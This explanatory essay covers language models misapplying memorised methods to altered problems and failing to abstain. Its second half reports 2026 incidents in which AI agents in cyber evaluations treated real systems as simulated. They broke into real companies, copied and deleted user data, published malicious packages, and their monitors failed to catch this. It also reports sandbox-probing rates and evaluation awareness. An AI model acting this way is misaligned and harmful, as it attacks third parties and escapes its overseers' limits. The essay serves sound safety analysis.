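In one problem, ten people sit round a table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three are neighbours is 10 in 120, or 1/12. In the changed version, the three give talks in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 720 ordered choices. Any of the ten people can speak second, and the two neighbours can speak in either order, so 20 of the choices qualify and the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It solved the changed problem in half of 20 attempts, so it could do the necessary mathematics but did not do it reliably.

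The same weakness appears in medical questions, where a wrong answer could matter more. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. On those 68 questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, fell from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 fell from 55 to 29, and the other three models each lost between 18 and 25.

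*A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* uses the same substitution to remove wording that might lead a model to a learned answer. The substitution also makes the question harder, because choosing "none of the others" requires ruling out every other option, while someone can pick the best option on a list without being sure that the rest are wrong. Bedi and colleagues' stronger claim, that a model that really reasoned would do equally well on both versions, is therefore too strict. The drop in performance measures both reliance on familiar answers and this extra difficulty.

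Shelly Soffer and colleagues tested language models on altered versions of well-known ethical cases. In a riddle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The surgeon is his mother. When the researchers stated outright that the father was the surgeon, some models still answered that it was the mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York health system that took part in the study. In the usual version of another case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. When the researchers wrote that the parents had agreed, many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

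### Riddles with the trick removed

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested some newer models on riddles that normally need an inventive answer and on versions with the trick removed, where a literal answer is correct. The table gives its estimates in percent, under lenient marking. The last column gives the share of the changed riddles on which the model still reasoned as if there were a trick.

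| Model | Original correct | Changed correct | Looked for a trick anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8 | 48.3 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5 | 46.6 | 58.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 61.6 | 37.3 |

By 2026, some models still had this weakness, but not all did. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly closed its predecessor's gap between the original and changed riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the originals and worst on the changed riddles, well behind the smaller Haiku 4.5. The margins of error are wide, at 20 to 43 percent for Opus 4.6 on the changed riddles, but far too small to explain the difference between its score and Gemini 3.1 Pro's. General ability is evidently a poor guide to how a model will do on such a test, so someone choosing a model would have to test it directly.

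### Memory, typing errors or too little thought

The simplest explanation is that the original problem appeared many times in the model's training text, and the model repeats the solution. Word-for-word memorization does occur. The MATH benchmark has one part that developers use for training and another meant only for testing. MetaMath-13B, a small model trained for mathematics, solved 32 percent of the original problems from the training part but only 5 percent of those from the test part. After simple changes to the problems, it solved about 8 percent from each part, which shows that its advantage on the training problems had depended on remembering the original versions.

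The stronger models show no such pattern. After hard changes to the problems, o1-mini's score fell by 15 points on those from the training part and 17 on those from the test part. This is not conclusive, because the test part is public and may also have been in o1-mini's training data. But Huang and colleagues compared the models' full answers to the original and changed problems and found only one pair that matched word for word. They concluded that models remember a method and apply it without checking that it still fits.

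The image problems in RoR-Bench support this account. In one picture, a pattern of shaded diamonds seems to get darker from top to bottom, although each diamond gets darker from bottom to top. The original question is about the whole pattern, and the changed one is about each diamond. OpenAI's larger models tended to name the famous illusion that such pictures illustrate. GPT-4.5 scored 91 percent on the original image questions and 18 percent on the changed ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which usually did not name the illusion, scored 58 and 34 percent. Recognising the illusion seems to have helped models answer the original questions but made them more likely to get the changed ones wrong.

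A kinder explanation is that the model treats the changed word as a typing error. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people type "drifting" in the boat question by mistake for every one who means it. A model that answers 12 hours then satisfies ten people out of eleven. Hakuto-R's altitude filter was sensible over flat ground for the same reason, since a surprising measurement there was probably an error. But unlike a lander, which has to act on one interpretation, a chatbot could give both answers or state what it had assumed.

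Yan and colleagues tested whether the models were treating the changes as typing errors by telling them that the problems contained no errors and that they should follow the literal wording. The average score on the changed problems rose by only 5 points, though o1 gained 11, so guesses about typing errors can explain only a small part of the 52-point gap, unless the models ignored the instruction. With the same instruction, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82 to 44 percent, partly because it became pedantic. When asked whether a coin game was fair, for example, it replied that nobody had defined fairness. The typing-error explanation fits the transfusion case even less well, because a typing error could not turn a refusal into a statement that the parents had agreed.

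The evidence is divided on whether more reasoning helps, as it should if the models fail because they answer too quickly. On RoR-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27 percent on the changed problems without extended reasoning and 25 percent with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved only from 21 to 24 percent, although reasoning raised its score on the originals from 74 to 82. But on the competition problems, hard changes lowered the score of the ordinary version of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 21 points and that of the reasoning version by 14. The two reasoning models also lost the least on the medical exam, though they differed from the other four in many other ways.

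These results are compatible if reasoning helps a model work out a difficult solution or check a list of options, but does not make it reread the question. In the boat problem, o1 began by adding the boat's speed to the water's. Every later step was correct, and more steps would not have helped unless the model had gone back to the word "drifting".

People also fall for trick questions when they do not expect them, so Yan and colleagues tried warning nine of the models by showing them five other changed problems with solutions. Scores rose by 10 points on average, and o1's rose from 30 to 44 percent. The lack of warning therefore accounted for part of the gap, but most of it remained.

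Showing a model the original problem and its solution can both correct errors and cause new ones. On the competition problems with hard changes, it corrected 24 to 40 percent of the large commercial models' errors but added new errors equal to 18 to 40 percent of the original number. Most models gained less than 5 points overall. This matters for software that looks up similar past cases before a model answers, because Huang and colleagues found that a standard search by meaning would almost always retrieve the original for a changed problem. The model would then receive a worked example of the wrong method.

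Together, the experiments best support the explanation that familiar wording triggers a memorized method. They do not show why Gemini 3.1 Pro largely avoids the error, and explaining this would help designers more than measuring the gap again.

### Questions that have no answer

The low scores on problems with no solution raise the wider question of whether language models can abstain. Under Chow's rule, a classifier abstains when its best answer is too likely to be wrong, but a model that writes free text must also detect that a question is unanswerable and state this in its response.

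In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 collections. Some questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. The researchers also made their own questions by deleting the background from ordinary mathematics and science problems. An answer counted as abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. The researchers used another language model to mark the answers, and its marks matched human marks 88 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

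Results ranged from almost perfect on one collection of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on one set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models did little better than small ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that reasoning training made results worse, with abstention falling by 24 percent on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the focus of the training, and the models often invented the missing facts.

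They also varied how long one of these models could reason before answering. With more time, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. Results for o1 were mixed.

The researchers suspect that the training reward is the cause. Chow's rule implies that a model should always guess if a wrong answer is penalized no more than abstaining. Training that uses only problems with a known answer also never rewards a model for responding that there is none. In one family of models whose developers had published each stage of training, earlier stages mostly improved abstention, and the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced it.

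The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally register whether a problem can be solved but fail to say so, and it proposes a way to make them abstain more often. If that is right, the models assess the problem partly correctly but respond to it wrongly, as Waymo's car did when it detected floodwater and only slowed down. Designers might then use the doubt to trigger a fallback. They would have to accept some false alarms, because counting doubts in the reasoning as abstention also flagged more answerable questions.

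An easier remedy is to give the model an instruction describing the kinds of question it should not answer. This made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without making them refuse many more answerable questions. But it works only for the kinds of question that somebody thought to describe, as with any other list of prepared situations.

### New games and familiar ones

Newer models have meanwhile become much better at tasks that are obviously new. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. The games use no language and require only basic concepts, such as what an object is. People can solve all of them. The score depends on both the share of games solved and how many actions the player takes compared with people.

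In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 percent on the games. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people who thought aloud as they played, reports that by October language models could do well with an effective *harness*. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, carries out its moves and manages what it retains from earlier turns. A score therefore reflects both the model and its harness.

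Although the harness may account for part of it, this improvement is evidence against the view that such systems can only repeat what they learned in training. It is much weaker evidence about whether they notice that a familiar case has changed. A player of these games knows from the start that the rules are unknown, and each move provides evidence about them. In the boat problem, the model isn't told that anything has changed, and it gets no feedback before it answers.

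Familiar ideas also help players in the games more often than they mislead them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* found that both people and language models guessed some of the rules by analogy before testing them. The paper suggests that future games should include rules that contradict common sense, as an earlier test called Mars does. Mars changes how terrain and creatures behave, so a player who relied on the usual associations would make mistakes.

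Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a system can have one of these abilities without the other. It was among the systems that scored below 1 percent on the games in March 2026, yet it answered 91 percent of the riddles correctly once the trick was removed. A system could also do well on the games and badly on the riddles, and its score on the games would not reveal that weakness.

Researchers could test this directly by letting a system master one of the games, then changing a single rule without telling it, much as researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. They could count how many of the system's moves still follow the old rule before it changes its plan. A wasted move does little harm in a game, but an agent working on real computers can do damage before it notices the change. In 2026, some agents misjudged whether their surroundings were real.

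## AI agents that took real systems for a simulation, 2026

An AI agent learns about its surroundings mostly from text, such as its instructions, the files it opens and the replies from other computers. If the instructions describe the surroundings wrongly, the agent has to detect the error from the other text. In 2026, several agents failed to do this during security tests and broke into the computers of real organisations.

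The tests were *capture-the-flag exercises*, in which the tester hides secret information, the flag, on a computer in a made-up company's network, and the agent has to break in and find it. Developers use these exercises before releasing a model to measure how well it could carry out a cyberattack. They switch off the safeguards that would block such attacks in the released product, because otherwise the test would measure the safeguards rather than the model's ability.

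Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in exercises built by an outside testing firm, Irregular. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left them connected. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

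On 9 September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that the July review had missed. After finding it, Anthropic had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

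### What each model took the real systems to be

These agents write out their reasoning between actions, so investigators can read what an agent wrote about its surroundings, though the written reasoning may not include everything that affects its choices.

| Model | What its reasoning stated about the real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They belonged to the exercise | It used up its processing allowance |
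| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | They were real, but part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | They were simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped the attack |

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional company had almost the same name as a real one. After failing to find the flag on the simulated target, the model found the real company's website. In its reasoning, it described the site as real, with real users, but treated it as a permitted target because the site was reachable and the name matched. The model copied user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account.

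Mythos 5 published harmful software in PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python packages, expecting a fictional company's computers to install it. PyPI removed it within the hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks all fifteen belonged to security firms that check new packages. The model then got into one firm's database. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it went on to conclude that the internet it had reached was simulated.

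The internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, tested at length whether the internet was real, and decided that it was a sealed replica. The model took neighbouring computers for other contestants' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

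The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the exercise had become impossible and tried to abort, but a second misconfiguration had disabled the abort command. It tried to abort seven more times, and between attempts it kept looking for the flag and broke into a third party's computer.

Both models' prepared response was to keep searching for the flag, which made sense only if the exercise had a solution. Neither had a working fallback. Anthropic tested how much the missing fallback mattered by replaying the internal model's run with an added instruction saying it could end an impossible task without penalty. When the replays started at the point where the target went down, the model ended the task within four turns every time. It did so within ten turns in only 40 percent of the replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet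 was real. A fallback is evidently most useful before the agent starts looking for another way to complete the task.

### How the models explained away the evidence

Mythos 5 encountered many signs that the internet was real. When PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups got in its way, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it was again treating the internet as a simulation. It did not recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, and took this as evidence that the internet was fake, although the authorities were genuine. When security firms' scanners installed its package, it described the scanners as scripted actors.

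It also took the date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. Any model could make this mistake. People use a model after its training text was written, so the model should expect the real date to be later than that text.

To test whether Mythos 5 could interpret the signs correctly, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each computer reply from the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the replies to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, at 66 percent against 31 percent, during the period when it was debating whether the systems were real. As with the drifting boat, the models had the information they needed, but the context led them to the familiar interpretation, that they were in a simulation.

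The researchers also paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it said they might in about 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. Once, when asked for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5 percent. When the researchers then asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1 to 2 percent or less. When they asked this after it had admitted some chance of harm, it claimed complete certainty that there was none in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 percent.

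A misassessment that became fixed seems to explain only part of the incident. In another experiment, the researchers made it more obvious that the internet was real by editing the replies just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent with or without the edits. Only a line stating that the computer was on the public internet kept it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of replays.

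Mythos 5 seems to have partly reversed the usual order of assessing a situation and then choosing a response, so that the course of action it had already chosen influenced its assessment. Making it better at assessing situations would not fix this by itself.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly judged that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission. It went ahead against the real company in 69 percent of replays, and in 67 percent after the researchers added a record showing that the business was several years old. When they added a notice forbidding access, the rate fell to 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions only read data. When a note from the operator forbade access, the rate fell to zero.

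These experiments have weaknesses. Each replay started partway through a run, when the model was already misbehaving or close to it, and Anthropic used other models to classify most of the answers. The company also used tools meant to read a model's internal activity, but it calls their results only weakly suggestive. Comparisons between edited and unedited replays are more reliable than any single percentage.

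Nearly all the evidence also comes from the company that made the models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and employees, initially for eight weeks, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes. Two METR publications from the autumn cover other subjects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's August risk report. METR's study of 5 November concerns how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

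### How much doubt should stop an agent

An agent in a security exercise is right to start out confident that it is in a simulation, because only about one in 23,500 of the runs in Anthropic's July review broke into a real organisation. The question is how quickly evidence should reduce that confidence, and how confident the agent should still be before it takes an action that would be harmful if the system were real.

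Suppose an agent starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that it is in a simulation. It then meets signs of reality, each 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes's rule, each sign divides the odds by 20. These figures are invented.

| Signs of reality | Odds in favour of a simulation | Probability that the system is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 500 to 1 | 0.2% |
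| 2 | 25 to 1 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 1.25 to 1 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.06 to 1 | 94% |

An agent that acted on whichever explanation was more likely would continue through the third sign and stop only at the fourth. But the two possible mistakes are not equally bad, so the threshold depends on the harm from each, as it did when the Cruise car had to choose between moving and waiting. If $H$ is the harm of continuing when the system is real and $B$ is the benefit of continuing when it is simulated, the agent should continue only while the odds of a simulation exceed $H/B$.

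If breaking into a real company is 1,000 times as bad as leaving an exercise unfinished, the agent should continue only if the odds that it is in a simulation are better than 1,000 to 1. It should therefore stop after the first sign that the target is real, even though a simulation is still 500 times as likely.

Under the rule, it also hardly mattered that Mythos 5 lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real. At a 5 percent chance, continuing is justified only if a real attack would be less than 19 times as bad as an unfinished exercise. At 1 percent the limit is 99 times, so if a real attack would be at least that bad, continuing is unjustified in both cases.

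The table is unfair to the models in one respect, because it treats the signs as independent when one convincing imitation of the internet may reproduce them all. If one simulation in 100 were a perfect imitation, the odds in favor of a simulation could never fall below 100 to 1, however many signs appeared. The internal research model proposed this kind of explanation, a sealed replica, and Anthropic points out that such exercises often include realistic details. This is a good reason for an agent to remain unsure, but it does not justify an attack, because 100 to 1 is far short of the 1,000 to 1 that an attack would require. If an imitation could reproduce everything, no further evidence could settle the question, so the agent would have to decide based on the possible harm.

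Anthropic's published principles for Claude contain similar advice. A model may point out that it could be in a test, but "it's also prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

An agent that followed this advice strictly would refuse every capture-the-flag exercise, because every attack would do harm if the target were real. Developers then could not measure what the agent can do. Testers can solve this by naming the permitted targets, so that the agent can attack those and apply the strict rule to everything else. In all four incidents, the prompts left out which systems were in scope.

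### Three readings of the incidents

In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as mainly an operational failure. The company had given its models false information, the internet connection was already open, and the models kept to their assigned task. Anthropic contrasted this with an incident that month in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. A source told the news site Axios that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on how the exercises should run.

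The main objection is that a model that sees signs of a real system should stop, whatever it has been told. Anthropic largely accepted this in September. It withdrew its claim that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing a task, along with the misconfiguration.

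A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports the objection. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, but Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute found that telling the model a real person was involved did not make attacks less frequent, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*.

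Training may explain part of this behaviour. Developers train agents largely in simulated environments, and Anthropic suspects that this biases models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that the website or application was fake, and it was correct every time. Those episodes therefore gave it little chance to learn that this justification does not hold for real systems. The CoinRun agent's training had a similar gap, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

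On the third view, the network should enforce permission instead of leaving it to the model's judgement. In the documentation for one of its agent products, Anthropic states that a model's behaviour is not a security control and advises customers to allow connections only to the destinations an agent needs, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). Like the switching program in Sha's Simplex architecture, a blocked connection works without anyone having to find out whether the model is mistaken, biased or reckless.

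This view is weak because people configure networks, and in these incidents they configured them wrongly. Many useful agents also need some internet access, and permission to connect to a site covers everything the agent can do there. An agent given access to a software registry to install packages may also be able to publish one.

A run-time monitor may make the same mistake as the model it checks. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, also based on a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers showed it only the actions and results, it flagged about 50 percent. Claude's review of 9.2 million transcripts could have the same weakness, although it found all four known incidents again.

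Another monitor, which approves or denies each action of Anthropic's coding agent, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7 percent of the internal model's actions, perhaps because they looked like an ordinary exercise. Monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents reliably caught all of this behaviour, but this was an easier test because the designers knew what to look for.

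The operational reading best explains how the incidents became possible, since none of the four would have happened on a sealed network, but it does not explain well what the models did once they were online. It is still the most practical guide for anyone running such agents now, because engineers can check a network before a test begins, whereas Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how Mythos 5 would behave.

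### A Gemini model in the same firm's tests

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into the systems of three companies in May 2026, during an exercise run by Irregular. The circumstances were much the same. The exercise had internet access by mistake, and its fictional company shared a name with a real one. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases as soon as it recognised that the companies were real.

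Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had believed the sites to be part of its test, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google said it had not needed to announce the incidents, because its safety checks had worked as intended. It also said that the companies had suffered no harm and that the model was not misaligned, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

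Anthropic's internal research model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 did not stop. ETV Bharat, which contrasts Gemini with Claude, is therefore partly wrong to claim that Claude did not stop. In July Anthropic took some encouragement from the research model's behaviour because that model was its newest. But when the researchers replayed the run from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 actions to reach an even chance of stopping, and if its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped.

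Gemini's record of three stops out of three is better, but the sample is very small. A model that stopped only 37 percent of the time would still stop three times in a row one time in 20. Replays like Anthropic's would show how dependable Gemini's behaviour was. In all three cases, Gemini recognised the companies only after breaking in, so stopping limited the damage but did not prevent the intrusions.

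### Coding agents and live systems

Far more people use agents to write and run software than to test cyberattacks. The similar danger for them is that an agent changes a *production system*, the live one that customers rely on, as if it were a test copy. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was building an app with it and had told it to change nothing. The agent was working directly on live data, and Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases. It is not clear that the agent took the database for a test copy, so this is at most a related case.

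Anthropic studied the problem in simulated tasks that involved software engineering, data engineering and running computer services. The agents could complete these tasks only by probing or breaking the boundary of their *sandbox*, the closed-off environment they were supposed to stay in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 percent, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Some agents therefore try to cross the boundary even when the task does not ask for an attack. These percentages do not measure how often this happens in ordinary work, where most tasks have a permitted solution.

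Exame describes a later Anthropic test that gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. The newest models used forbidden resources much less often than Mythos 5 had, and stating the environment's rules explicitly reduced attempts to get around them.

Engineers make test copies as similar to the live system as they can, so the two may return exactly the same output. When that happens, no person or AI agent can tell them apart, however good their judgement. Engineers therefore have to add a difference, for example by giving the agent a password that works only on the test copy.

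### What the developers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its reviewers first found signs of internet access, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions under which outside testers could resume work on unreleased models without the usual safeguards:

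- Testers must verify before every evaluation that the network is sealed, and arrange any exception with Anthropic.
- They should have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision before the real test.
- They must confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents whose target is missing tend to look elsewhere.
- The prompt must list what is in and out of scope.
- A monitor must follow each run, alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes out of scope.

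The prompt must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the claim becomes false and can lead the model to treat whatever it finds as fake, while the instruction still applies. But an instruction may become less effective during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when the researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before a harmful action, but in 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. The four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so the monitor is needed in addition to a rule in the opening prompt.

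Irregular said it had fixed all the known problems on its side, and the AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Anthropic also changed its training. While developing Mythos 5, it trained one version of the model with some impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and another version without them. It released the version without the tasks because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. It now considers that decision a mistake. In a later comparison that scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, a version trained with more tasks of this type averaged 2.8 and the released model averaged 4.1.

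In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. Because they were right, the test does not show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a fake one.

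This problem may grow as models get better at recognising tests. cheema notes that treating the situation as a test influenced Mythos 5.2's actions in 43 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's audits, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, and criticises the company for saying little about how the model's behaviour changed. A model that is more careful when it suspects a test will look safer in audits than it is in use. Mythos 5 cited its belief that it was in a simulation as a reason to be less careful, and a test could make a model that reasons this way look more dangerous than it is.
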